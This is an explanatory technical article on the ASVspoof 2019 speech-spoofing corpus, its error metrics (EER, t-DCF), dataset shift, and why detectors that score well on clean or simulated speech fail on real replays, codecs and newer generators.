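# ASVspoof 2019 and its degraded versions: why low error rates on clean speech do not carry over

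## Spoofing detectors, the equal error rate and dataset shift

ASVspoof 2019 is a public corpus of genuine and fake speech for training and testing programs that tell the two apart. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which uses a voice as proof of identity. The corpus comes from the third in a series of open competitions on defending speaker verification against forged voices. The best entry in each half of the 2019 competition had an error rate below 0.5%. Detection programs do much worse when the speech has crossed a telephone network, when a newer generator has made the fakes, or when the genuine speakers recorded themselves at home instead of in a studio.

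### Speaker verification and how attackers fool it

To use speaker verification, a bank customer first records an enrolment utterance. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, a program compares the new utterance with the enrolment and computes a score, which is higher the more alike the two voices are. The program accepts the claim if the score exceeds a preset threshold. Verifiers are good at rejecting ordinary impostors, who speak in their own voices, but have little defence against speech made to resemble the customer's.

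Such speech is called "spoofed", and speech that a person really spoke is called "bona fide". An attacker can use text-to-speech synthesis, which turns typed text into audio in the target's voice, or voice conversion, which changes the timbre of someone else's recording while keeping the words. The attacker can also record the target and play the recording back, which is called replay and needs no generator. Synthesis now takes little effort. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes systems that clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, and cites a large online experiment in which listeners caught only about 73% of the fakes.

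The ASVspoof organisers sort attacks by how they reach the system. In the logical access (LA) scenario, synthetic or converted speech enters the system without passing through a microphone, for instance over a phone line. In the physical access (PA) scenario, a loudspeaker replays a recording to the system's microphone.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector is a program that gives an utterance a single score, which is higher when the speech is more likely to be genuine (bona fide) rather than spoofed. The ASVspoof papers call it a countermeasure, or CM. It needs only the audio of the utterance, with no enrolment recording or claimed identity. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector rejects any utterance that scores at or below it.

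*ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a baseline detector that cuts the audio into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds and summarises the spectrum of each window in 60 numbers. Training fits one statistical model to the numbers from bona fide speech and another to those from spoofed speech. The score for a new utterance is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its numbers under the two models. Many later detectors are neural networks that skip the hand-made summary. AASIST, a baseline in the most recent competition, takes four seconds of raw waveform, or 64,000 samples. In both designs the score depends on whatever separated the two classes in the training recordings, whether or not it is related to spoofing.

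### Two error rates and the point where they meet

A detector can make two mistakes. A false rejection is bona fide speech that it flags as spoofed, and a false acceptance is spoofed speech that it lets through as bona fide. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, estimate both by counting. For a threshold τ:

FR(τ) = (bona fide utterances scoring τ or less) ÷ (all bona fide utterances)

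FA(τ) = (spoofed utterances scoring more than τ) ÷ (all spoofed utterances)

The ASVspoof papers call the first rate the miss rate and the second the false alarm rate. This can confuse newcomers, who would expect a false alarm to mean that the detector flagged a genuine caller as a spoof.

Raising τ can only increase false rejections and reduce false acceptances, so the two rates cross. The equal error rate (EER) is their value at the crossing, and lower is better. In an invented example, five bona fide utterances score 4.1, 3.2, 2.5, 1.4 and −0.3, and five spoofed ones score 0.6, −0.8, −1.5, −2.2 and −3.0.

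| Threshold τ | Bona fide scores at or below τ | False rejection | Spoofed scores above τ | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | none | 0% | −0.8, 0.6 | 40% |
| −0.5 | none | 0% | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.0 | −0.3 | 20% | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 20% | none | 0% |
| 2.0 | −0.3, 1.4 | 40% | none | 0% |

At τ = 0 the detector rejects one genuine speaker in five and accepts one fake in five, so the EER is 20%. Kinnunen and colleagues note that a finite set of scores may not have an exact EER. If we remove the lowest-scoring fake (−3.0), the detector at τ = 0 still rejects 20% of genuine speakers but accepts 25% of fakes. No threshold now makes the two rates equal, so the evaluator has to interpolate.

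The EER depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to all ten moves the crossing to τ = 5 but leaves the EER at 20%. The evaluator finds the crossing afterwards, using the true labels, whereas a bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in and may then see far more errors. In *ASVspoof 5*, the results paper of the latest competition, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for dropping the EER as the main measure. The other is that the two kinds of error are not equally important.

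Researchers also calculate the EER of speaker verifiers, with impostors in place of fakes, and can use it to measure how much damage spoofing does. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers' verifier had an EER of 2.48% on the LA data when it faced only ordinary impostors, and almost 65% when it faced fakes from one generator, labelled A16 in the corpus. An EER above 50% means that the verifier tended to score the fakes higher than the customer's own voice.

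### The t-DCF and the ASV floor

The EER does not account for the verifier, so the 2019 competition ranked its entries by the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), the average cost of the mistakes that detector and verifier make together. The evaluator decides beforehand what each mistake costs and how often each kind of caller turns up. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) gives a banking example in which rejecting a customer costs 1, accepting an impostor or a fake costs 10, and fakes make up a small share of the attempts, such as 1% or 5%. With the verifier held fixed, the cost is t-DCF(τ) = C₀ + C₁·FR(τ) + C₂·FA(τ). C₂ grows with the share of fakes that the verifier would accept, so a fake that the verifier would reject adds little to the total. C₀ is the "ASV floor", the cost of the verifier's own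 mistakes, which remains even with a perfect detector. Evaluators then divide the total by the cost of a detector that accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever is lower, so a value of 1 means the detector is no help. On this scale Nautsch and colleagues put the floor at 0.0627 for LA, where the best entry reached 0.0692, and at 0.1354 for PA, where the best reached 0.1437. Todisco and colleagues list the same LA entry at 0.0069 because the formula behind the original ranking left out the floor, so t-DCF values from different papers are comparable only if the same formula produced them.

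### Dataset shift

Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution P(y, x) differs between the training data and the data a detector later has to score, where x is the measurable features of a recording and y is its class, bona fide or spoofed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) wrote the standard typology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

Their classification of shifts depends on the direction of causation. In credit card fraud, one of their examples, the customer's behaviour determines the label, whereas in medical diagnosis the disease determines the symptoms. Spoofing detection resembles diagnosis, because how an utterance was produced determines what the audio contains. For problems of this type, P(y, x) = P(x | y) · P(y), and either factor can change between training and testing.

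**Changed class proportions.** When only P(y) changes, the typology calls it prior probability shift. The audio example is a phone line on which fakes are rare. The EER does not register this, since each rate counts within a single class. What changes is how far anyone can trust an alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 1% of genuine calls and wrongly accepts 1% of fakes, and 100,000 calls come in:

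| Fakes among the calls | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 79,200 | 200 | 99.7% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 950 | 84% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The top row is close to the main test set of ASVspoof 5, the latest competition, which holds 542,086 spoofed utterances and 138,688 bona fide ones. In their cost function, the organisers assume that only 5% of speech is spoofed in real use (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). For a bank, one in a thousand is also a plausible guess, and at that rate ten out of eleven alarms would concern real customers.

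A codec compresses audio for transmission or storage and then restores it. Narrowband telephony samples speech 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz. Wideband speech is sampled 16,000 times a second and keeps frequencies up to 8 kHz. AMR, a telephone codec, compresses the narrowband signal to between 4.75 and 12.2 kilobits a second, less than a tenth of the 128 kilobits a second it needs uncompressed at 16 bits per sample. The room, microphone, codec and transmission make up the channel, meaning everything that alters speech between the speaker's mouth and the audio file.

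A codec alters both bona fide and fake speech without changing their labels, but it can remove the traces on which a score depends. Suppose the ten utterances from the worked example go through a phone codec and eight scores stay the same. One bona fide utterance drops from 1.4 to 0.2, and one fake rises from −0.8 to 0.9 because it lost some telltale noise above 4 kHz. The error rates now meet at τ = 0.4, where two bona fide utterances fall below the threshold and two fakes lie above it. The EER has doubled to 40% with the same speakers and detector.

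**The make-up of a class changes** when its recordings come from a new source. For spoofed speech, the new source is usually a new generator. XTTS, one of the generators used for the ASVspoof 5 fakes, imitates a speaker without any training on that speaker's voice, and its output may not contain the flaws of the 2019 systems. Bona fide speech can also come from a new source. The genuine utterances in ASVspoof 2019 come from VCTK, a collection of sentences that about a hundred people read aloud in a sound-absorbing chamber. A volunteer's audiobook reading recorded on a laptop is also genuine, but it contains room echo and microphone noise that no bona fide training example had, so a detector may well reject it.

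In the typology of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the codec, the new generator and the home recording all count as "concept shift", because each changes P(x | y). The name fits speech a little awkwardly, as nobody has redefined what genuine speech is. They reserve the more common term "covariate shift" for problems like credit card fraud, where the features determine the label. P(x | y) and P(y) can also change together, which they regard as rarer and, with the methods of the time, impossible to solve. This is unlikely to be rare for speech detectors, because a bank that installs one trained on ASVspoof 2019 gets phone codecs, newer generators, unfamiliar microphones and a small share of fakes all at once.

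### The ASVspoof series

Successive competitions have included more of these changes in the test itself. The series grew out of a special session at Interspeech 2013. ASVspoof 2015 covered synthetic and converted speech, ASVspoof 2017 covered replay, and the 2019 edition was the first with all three, in separate LA and PA parts. For the next edition, according to the evaluation plan *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organisers sent the LA speech across telephone and internet-telephony networks and added a "deepfake" task with no verifier to protect. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, replaced the studio speakers with almost 2,000 volunteers who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. It also added neural codecs and adversarial attacks, which filter a fake to mislead the detector or the verifier.

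### Correct and still optimistic

The best LA entry of 2019, a combination of seven neural networks, had an EER of 0.22%, and the best PA entry had 0.39%. These figures are correct for the ASVspoof 2019 test sets, and a higher EER on phone calls would not refute them. All the speakers in the LA test, and eleven of the thirteen generators behind its fakes, were absent from the training data. However, the source speech was all recorded in the same chamber, under conditions that Todisco and colleagues describe as identical, and none of it passed through a phone line. Using the 0.22% as a forecast for a call centre therefore assumes that newer generators, other recording conditions and phone transmission do not affect the error rate.

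Clean recordings may make a detector look either better or worse than it is. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, the paper on the design of the new database, suspect that studio recordings exaggerate how reliable detectors are. They also note that a generator that learns a voice from studio speech produces better fakes than an attacker with a few clips of the victim could expect to make, which may increase false acceptances. Finding out which effect is larger requires running the same detector, unchanged, on other audio.

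## How the logical access corpus was built

All the genuine speech in the logical access (LA) part of ASVspoof 2019 comes from studio readings in VCTK, the Voice Cloning Toolkit corpus, whose speakers are all native speakers of English. The organisers took 107 speakers (46 men and 61 women), reduced the audio from 96 kHz to 16 kHz, and divided the speakers into three groups with no overlap (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, *ASVspoof 2019*, 2019).

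| Partition | Speakers | Bona fide utterances | Spoofed utterances | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | A01 to A06 |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | A01 to A06 |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | A07 to A19 |

Researchers train a detector on the training partition, use the development partition to choose between versions of it, and report its error rate on the evaluation partition. About nine in ten utterances in each partition are fake. In the development partition, 10 speakers play customers and 10 play ordinary impostors. In the evaluation partition, 48 play customers and 19 play ordinary impostors. This distinction matters only for the speaker verifier, since a detector should accept both groups as bona fide.

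The organisers also had to create the fake speech. They set aside 200 utterances per speaker for building the generators and used none of them elsewhere in the corpus. They built the generators for the training and development fakes from one pool of these utterances, and those for the evaluation fakes from another. The text-to-speech systems generated sentences of the same kind as VCTK's, and the voice conversion systems converted impostors' recordings into the voices of customers of the same sex. Nautsch and colleagues accept that the clean speech used to build the generators is unrepresentative, and suggest that fakes built from noisier speech might fool verifiers less often and be easier to detect.

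### Seventeen generators behind nineteen labels

In most speech generators, an acoustic model predicts numbers that describe the spectrum and pitch of the speech from moment to moment, and a waveform generator (or vocoder) turns those numbers into audio. University and company laboratories spent more than six months producing 17 systems that combine different versions of these two stages.

Six "known" generators, A01 to A06, made all the fake speech in the training and development partitions. Four use text-to-speech and two use voice conversion. Eleven "unknown" generators appear only in the evaluation partition. The remaining two, A16 and A19, use the same algorithms as A04 and A06, rebuilt on the evaluation speakers' voices. The organisers withheld the details of the attacks until the competition was over, so no team could tune its detector to the unknown ones.

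A04 (and therefore A16) cuts up recorded speech and joins the pieces in a new order. Each piece is a diphone, which runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. The program chooses each piece by balancing how well it fits its context against how smoothly it joins its neighbours in spectrum and pitch. Pieces that were adjacent in the original recording stay together, and the program smooths the other joins over a single pitch period. The output is mostly real speech, so the spectrum within each piece looks genuine. The same method was the hardest attack to detect in the 2015 competition.

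A10 is fully neural. A network trained separately for speaker verification condenses a few seconds of the target's speech into a list of numbers that represents the voice. Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model, uses these numbers and the text to produce a spectrogram, a map of energy by frequency and time, and the neural vocoder WaveRNN turns the spectrogram into sound. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues recruited 1,145 listeners, who imagined working in a bank's call centre and rated on a ten-point scale whether a voice was human and whether it matched an earlier recording of the customer. Ratings of how well the voice matched did not differ significantly between A10's fakes and the real customer (p = 0.81), and the difference in perceived humanness was marginal (p = 0.012). A11 is the same system with WaveRNN replaced by the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which needs no training, and listeners recognized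 its speech as fake much more easily.

A17 converts the speech of a real person. Its acoustic model, which A05 also uses, is a neural network that separates the words from the speaker's voice and then substitutes the target's voice. A05 generates the converted speech with a vocoder, whereas A17 modifies the source recording. It removes the source speaker's spectral shape, shifts the pitch, and filters what remains to match the target. The fake therefore keeps much of the fine structure of a human recording.

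All of these systems were built with VCTK speech, but some also used other recordings, a variety of sources that the genuine speech in the corpus lacks. A09's training data included proprietary voices. A13 starts from a commercial synthesiser built on 40 hours of a single speaker, A14 relies on a speech recogniser trained on about 3,000 hours of in-house data, and A15 uses vocoders pretrained on an in-house corpus.

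### What the design varies and what it holds constant

| Factor | Training and development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | A01 to A06 | eleven new, two repeated |
| Speakers | 40 | 67 others |
| Source of the genuine speech | VCTK | VCTK |
| Recording conditions | one chamber | the same chamber |
| Material | read English sentences | read English sentences |
| Codec and transmission | none | none |
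| Background noise | none added | none added |
| Share of fakes | about 90% | about 90% |

In terms of dataset shift, P(y) stays the same, the distribution of genuine speech changes only through new speakers, and the distribution of spoofed speech changes considerably. The organisers chose this design to test whether detectors could cope with unseen attacks. Holding the rest constant makes a rise in errors easy to attribute, but it also means the corpus tests only one kind of shift.

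The constant rows do not match the scenario well. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues define logical access by the example of telephone banking, where customers call from a landline or mobile phone through a microphone they choose, but the corpus contains no telephone speech. Inserting the fake speech after the microphone is a deliberate worst case, but genuine customers would still be talking into a phone.

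### How much the new generators cost the baselines

The organisers supplied two baseline detectors. B02 is the one already described, with 60 numbers per window and one statistical model for each class. B01 uses the same kind of models, but its input is 90 numbers from a constant-Q transform, which resolves low frequencies more finely than high ones. B01's EER rose from 0.43% on the development partition to 9.57% on the evaluation partition, and B02's rose from 2.71% to 8.09%.

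The table gives the EER for each evaluation generator in percent. The third column shows how much each generator degrades the performance of the speaker verifier, whose EER against ordinary impostors is 2.48%.

| Label | How it makes speech | Verifier | B01 | B02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | text-to-speech, vocoder plus neural filter | 59.68 | 0.00 | 12.86 |
| A08 | text-to-speech, neural source-filter vocoder | 40.39 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
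| A09 | text-to-speech, Vocaine vocoder | 8.38 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| A10 | text-to-speech, Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN | 57.73 | 15.16 | 18.97 |
| A11 | as A10, with Griffin-Lim | 59.64 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| A12 | text-to-speech, WaveNet vocoder | 46.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 |
| A13 | synthetic speech converted by waveform filtering | 46.78 | 26.15 | 9.57 |
| A14 | synthetic speech converted, STRAIGHT vocoder | 64.01 | 10.85 | 1.22 |
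| A15 | as A14, with a WaveNet vocoder | 58.85 | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| A16 | A04 again: joined pieces of recordings | 64.52 | 0.00 | 6.31 |
| A17 | human speech converted by waveform filtering | 3.92 | 19.62 | 7.71 |
| A18 | human speech converted, vocoder driven by cepstral features | 7.35 | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| A19 | A06 again: human speech converted by spectral filtering | 14.58 | 0.04 | 13.94 |
| All | | | 9.57 | 8.09 |

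From the development partition to the evaluation partition, B01's error rate rose 22-fold and B02's rose threefold. B01's error rate was a sixth of B02's on the development partition but higher on the evaluation partition, so choosing by development score would have selected the worse detector. The development score was therefore a poor predictor even within the corpus, where the room and microphone stayed the same.

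The speakers change too, so the new generators may not be the whole cause. Two algorithms are repeated, A04 as A16 and A06 as A19, which helps to separate the causes. B01's error rate was 0.00% on both A04 and A16, and 0.03% on A06 and 0.04% on A19, so new voices alone made almost no difference to it. B02's error rate rose from 4.90% to 6.31% on the first pair and from 5.27% to 13.94% on the second, so some of its loss comes from changes other than the algorithm.

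New generators are not necessarily hard to detect. B01's EER was below 0.2% on four of the eleven (A07, A08, A09 and A11). The waveform stage seems to matter most. A10 and A11 differ only in that stage, yet B01's EER was 15.16% on A10 and 0.08% on A11. Its EER was 0.94% on A05 in development but 19.62% on A17, which uses the same acoustic model and generates the waveform differently. Human listeners are sensitive to different flaws. They easily recognised A13 and A17 as fake, although B01 had its highest EERs on these two attacks.

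Nautsch and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the competition's five best fused entries, which combined several detectors. They sorted the attacks into known ones, "varied" ones that share either the acoustic model or the waveform generator with a training attack, and wholly new ones, in which both parts are new. The entries did about as well on the wholly new attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better. Their results on the varied attacks ranged widely, with much of the spread coming from one attack, A17. The organisers suggest that the wholly new generators may happen to leave traces similar to those of the known ones, or that something may be peculiar about the varied group.

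### Why A17 is the worst case

A17 produced the highest t-DCF of any attack for all twelve detectors that Nautsch and colleagues tabulate (the five best single ones, the five best fused ones and the two baselines). Todisco and colleagues also call it the hardest attack to detect. But it raises the verifier's EER only slightly, from 2.48% to 3.92%.

The weights in the t-DCF explain this. The verifier rejects most A17 fakes on its own, so the t-DCF gives little weight to a fake that gets past the detector, while the weight for rejecting a genuine customer stays the same. Todisco and colleagues put the ratio at about 26 to 1, which means that wrongly rejecting 1% of customers raises the t-DCF as much as letting 26% of A17 fakes through to the verifier. Against A17, a detector therefore does more harm than good unless it separates the fakes from genuine speech almost perfectly.

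Dividing by the cost of an uninformative detector raises the figures further. That cost is low for a weak attack, so the verifier's own errors take up a large part of the scale. Even a perfect detector would score 0.4218 on A17, compared with 0.0627 on all attacks together. The competition winner, T05, scored 0.4418 on A17, its worst case, so its own errors added only 0.02. The four fused entries behind it ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. The five best single detectors ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, all worse than the simple baseline B02 at 0.66.

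How much A17 matters depends on how the detector is used. A bank with a working speaker verifier can worry more about A10, which fools both the verifier and human listeners. A newsroom checking an anonymous recording has no verifier to catch what its detector misses, so the 19.62% error rate on A17 is a serious problem there.

### The 2019 ranking

Forty-eight teams entered the logical access half of the competition, and 27 of them beat both baselines. Teams could train only on speech from the corpus, and could alter the training audio only with non-speech material such as room responses. They had to score each utterance independently.

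The five best fused entries, ranked by t-DCF, had EERs of 0.22%, 1.86%, 2.64%, 3.45% and 3.56%. The five best single detectors had EERs between 4.04% and 7.01%, and two of them were statistical models of the same type as the baselines. T05, the entry with an EER of 0.22%, was an outlier. It combined four MobileNetV2-type networks, two ResNet-50s and a DenseNet-121, all designs from image recognition. The same team's single detector was not among the best five. The organisers later fused the 20 best single detectors using the evaluation scores, and still did not match T05. An EER of 0.22% means that T05 misclassified about 16 of the 7,355 genuine utterances and about 140 of the 63,882 fakes.

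### What detectors score on the clean test now

A single detector now does as well as those seven networks. *BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten detectors published in 2024 and 2025 with EERs between 0.15% and 0.74% on the LA evaluation partition, and reports 0.23% for its own. The main difference from 2019 is access to outside speech. Most current detectors are made by fine-tuning a network such as XLS-R on the LA training partition. XLS-R had already learned general features of speech from 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in 128 languages. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) reports a rerun of a released detector, XLS-R combined with AASIST, on 31,662 of the evaluation utterances. The EER was 0.21%, close to the 0.22% its developers had reported.

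At error rates this low, the test cannot rank detectors. The gap between 0.15% and 0.23% is about six genuine utterances. *Graph Attention Design Choices Matter* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of one detector that differ in a single type of layer, each trained from five random starting points. Six of the seven averaged between 0.55% and 0.65% on the LA evaluation partition, and the standard deviation between runs of the same version was 0.11 to 0.28 points, larger than most differences between versions. Two versions that tied at 0.63% averaged 13.24% and 11.09% on four other test sets, which include codecs and internet audio.

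Testing only on clean speech can lead developers to discard a useful component. When Ye and colleagues removed the part of their detector that analyses frequencies directly, the EER fell slightly on the LA evaluation partition, from 0.23% to 0.20%, but rose from 4.70% to 6.01% on recordings collected from the internet.

*DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit paper, compares six detectors on a sample of about 1,000 utterances and describes the benchmark as "largely saturated under controlled conditions." This seems right for fine-tuned detectors, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence by itself. AASIST's EER in that comparison is 1.00%, so the result depends on a handful of utterances.

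Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) go further in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, concluding that such benchmarks largely measure how well a model represents speech in general rather than how well it detects forgeries. They left XLS-R unchanged, averaged its internal features over each utterance, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The best layer gave an EER of 4.78%, which would have ranked second among the top single detectors of 2019. The experiment shows that a linear classifier can pick up much of the signal, but not what that signal is, since general speech features may well contain vocoder traces. The comparison with 2019 is also uneven, because those teams could not use outside speech. An EER of 4.78% is still about twenty times that of a fine-tuned detector.

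*Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (Shahriar, 2026) reports an error rate of 0.16% on ASVspoof 2019 LA for a network with only 159,875 parameters. This figure is not comparable with the evaluation results of the best detectors, which are thousands of times larger, because it comes from the development partition, where the fakes are made by the same six generators as in training. B01 had an error rate of 0.43% on that partition and 9.57% on the evaluation partition.

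Researchers have started to use the evaluation partition to check that training worked. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) classes the development and evaluation partitions as "in-family", because they share the training set's recording conditions, and leaves them out of its main average. It also trims silence from the ends of training utterances, since silence can carry artefacts of a particular dataset. The training partition remains popular. Ye and colleagues describe training on ASVspoof 2019 LA and then testing on several corpora as the prevailing practice. The detector in *When Normality Shifts* (November 2026) models normal speech using only the training partition's 2,580 bona fide utterances, so it learns what genuine speech sounds like from 20 people reading sentences in one room.

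## Simulated replay in the physical access corpus and its test against real replay

The organisers of ASVspoof 2019 made all the fakes in the physical access (PA) corpus by simulating the replay of real speech in software. The 0.39% error rate of the best PA entry therefore measures how well it detected replays simulated by one computer model. The organisers also recorded a small set of real replays and hid it among the test files, and the same entry had an error rate of 30.74% on that set.

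Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues give the example of a verifier mounted on the door of a goods warehouse. The warehouse owner chooses the microphone and fixes it in place. The attacker records an authorised person there as they speak to the verifier.

The 2017 competition had used real replays, but Sun and colleagues note that its devices and rooms were few compared with what attackers could use. Its recordings also contained background noise from the source database that was unrelated to replay. In a simulation, the organisers could vary one factor while holding the others constant and produce as many utterances as they wanted.

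### The simulated room

The organisers used Roomsimove, a program that computes a room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up from a single sharp click. The click arrives first by the direct path, then as a series of echoes. The program treats each echo as sound from a mirror image of the source behind a wall, with a delay that depends on the distance and a loudness that depends on how much the surfaces absorb. Convolving speech with the impulse response adds one delayed, weakened copy of the speech for every echo.

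Each simulated utterance depends on up to five factors, with three levels each. One factor is the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels.

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 2–5 m² | 5–10 m² | 10–20 m² |
| Reverberation time | 50–200 ms | 200–600 ms | 600–1,000 ms |
| Talker to verifier's microphone | 10–50 cm | 50–100 cm | 100–150 cm |
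| Attacker's recorder to talker | 10–50 cm | 50–100 cm | over 100 cm |
| Attacker's loudspeaker | perfect | high quality | low quality |

The first three factors define 27 environments and the last two define nine attacks, so there are 243 conditions. The program draws exact values within each level and places the talker and the microphone at random positions in the room. The talker always faces the microphone, the ceiling is 2.7 metres high, and the mouth and microphone are both at a height of 1.1 metres.

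In the evaluation partition, 670 VCTK utterances pass through all 27 environments, which gives 18,090 bona fide files. The 480 utterances that belong to customers also pass through all nine attacks in every environment, producing 116,640 replays. All 134,730 files come from the same 670 readings, so the partition is less varied than its size suggests. The evaluation rooms and loudspeakers differ from the training ones but fall into the same categories, so they are a milder test of generalisation than the new generators in the logical access (LA) half.

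### The simulated loudspeaker

To make the playback realistic, the organisers measured real devices. They placed each one a metre from a good microphone in a small, nearly echo-free room and played a tone that glides from low to high. An ideal loudspeaker would only change the loudness and timing of each frequency. A real one also adds overtones, so that when the tone passes 1 kHz, faint tones appear at 2 kHz, 3 kHz and above. By separating the response at the original frequency from the response at each overtone, the organisers could estimate five filters, h₁ to h₅. If u is the signal sent to the loudspeaker and ∗ stands for convolution, the simulated output is

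L(u) = h₁ ∗ u + h₂ ∗ u² + h₃ ∗ u³ + h₄ ∗ u⁴ + h₅ ∗ u⁵

The first term is the ordinary frequency response and the other four are distortion. The organisers left out the attacker's microphone, reasoning that loudspeakers distort much more.

The corpus designers measured 40 combinations of device and volume, covering phones, tablets, laptops, headphones, Bluetooth speakers and studio monitors. Only ten counted as high quality, which required a bandwidth above 10 kHz, a response reaching below 600 Hz, and an undistorted signal more than 100 decibels stronger than the distortion. An iPhone SE was high quality at a quarter of full volume but low quality at three quarters. The "perfect" loudspeaker, which adds no distortion, is hypothetical and serves as a worst case for replay detection.

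### Why reverberation gives replays away

Genuine speech also passes through the simulated room, because a genuine talker at the warehouse door stands in the same place as the attacker. If the organisers had used the studio recordings unchanged, any trace of an echo would have identified a fake. If x is the clean recording, r_s the room response from the talker's position to the verifier's microphone, and r_a the response from the talker to the attacker's recorder, the two classes are

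bona fide: r_s ∗ x

replayed: r_s ∗ L(r_a ∗ x)

Replayed speech passes through the room twice, once when the attacker records it and again when the loudspeaker plays it. With the perfect loudspeaker, L has no effect, so replayed and genuine speech differ only by r_a. If the room absorbs sound well and the recorder is 10 centimetres from the talker's mouth, r_a is close to a single click and the replay is almost identical to genuine speech. In a room with a long reverberation time, the second set of echoes is much easier to detect.

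Wang and colleagues found that the error rates of both baseline detectors fell as the reverberation time and the talker's distance from the microphone increased, while room size made little difference. Replays were harder to detect when they were played through better loudspeakers or recorded closer to the talker, and loudspeaker quality had a much larger effect.

Reverberation blurs the voice and makes the speaker verifier less accurate, so the combined cost (t-DCF) rises even as the detector improves. Nautsch and colleagues report that nearly all entries had their highest t-DCF in a small, echoing room with the talker more than a metre from the microphone. The best fused entry, T28, had a t-DCF of 0.2781 there, exactly the ASV floor. A building owner could lower the t-DCF by putting the door microphone somewhere with less echo.

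The simulation leaves out background noise such as ventilation, traffic and other voices, as well as hiss from the attacker's equipment. The omission matters more than it would in the LA corpus, where synthetic voices differ from real ones regardless of the room or codec. The fakes in the PA corpus are replayed real voices, so the channel is the only difference between the classes, and an error in modelling it changes what the detector has to learn.

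### The hidden recordings of real replay

The organisers recorded the real replays in a small meeting room and two offices, with talkers near the microphone and farther away. Twenty-six speakers provided 540 bona fide utterances, and the organisers made 2,160 replays of bona fide speech with several recorders and loudspeakers. They left these files out of the ranking. All the loudspeakers were high or low grade, and in the simulation these grades produce the attacks that are easier to detect.

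The table gives the EER of the five best single detectors, the five best fused entries and the two baselines, in percent.

| Detector | Simulated replay | Real replay |
|---|---|---|
| T28, single | 0.52 | 19.68 |
| T10, single | 1.08 | 37.04 |
| T45, single | 1.23 | 25.03 |
| T44, single | 1.29 | 41.11 |
| T53, single | 1.66 | 32.64 |
| T28, fused | 0.39 | 30.74 |
| T45, fused | 0.54 | 20.02 |
| T44, fused | 0.59 | 33.66 |
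| T10, fused | 0.66 | 32.04 |
| T24, fused | 0.77 | 31.67 |
| B01 | 11.04 | 12.73 |
| B02 | 13.54 | 29.44 |

At its EER of 19.68%, T28's single detector rejected about 106 of the 540 genuine utterances and accepted about 425 of the 2,160 replays. The simple baseline, B01, had 21 times that detector's error rate on simulated replay but the lowest error rate of all twelve on real replay. Anyone choosing a detector by its score on simulated replay would have picked T28's fused entry, which did worse on real replay than T28's single detector. For T10, T44 and T45, fusion reduced the error rate on both simulated and real replay.

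Nautsch and colleagues suggest two main explanations. The detectors may have over-fitted to the simulation, learning patterns that exist only in simulated data. They may also be less reliable in background noise, which is present in the real recordings but not in the simulated ones. The organisers consider noise the more likely cause, because results on real replays from the quieter rooms were closer to those on simulated data.

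The data cannot isolate the effect of noise, because real replays also differ from simulated ones in the speakers, the microphones, the attacker's recording equipment (which the simulation ignores) and the echoes of actual rooms. There were only three rooms, and the quietest may also differ from the others in its echoes. A cleaner test would have been to add noise to the simulated files and change nothing else, or to replay speech in a silent real room.

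B01's result does not settle the question either. A simple model's lower capacity to over-fit does not explain the result by itself, because B02 uses the same kind of statistical model with different features, and its error rate more than doubled. The difference could come from the features or from chance, since 26 speakers in three rooms are a small sample of the conditions in which an attacker might play a recording.

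### Training on simulation and testing in nine real rooms

The PA task of the 2021 competition tested this gap. Teams trained their detectors on the simulated 2019 corpus, and the organisers tested them on recordings from nine real rooms. The recordings used the same 670 VCTK utterances as the 2019 evaluation. The nine rooms, three verifier microphones and six talker positions give 162 environments. The evaluation set has 94,068 bona fide utterances and 627,264 replays.

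| | 2019 simulation | 2021 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 2–20 m² | 11–64 m² |
| Talker to microphone | 0.1–1.5 m | 0.5–2 m |
| Background noise | none | present |
| Where the attacker records | the room of the playback | that room or one of two others |
| Attacker's microphone | left out | three models |
| Genuine talker | clean recording, simulated room | clean recording played by a loudspeaker |

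Eight of the nine rooms are larger than any room in the simulation, so the test changes the geometry as well as adding noise.

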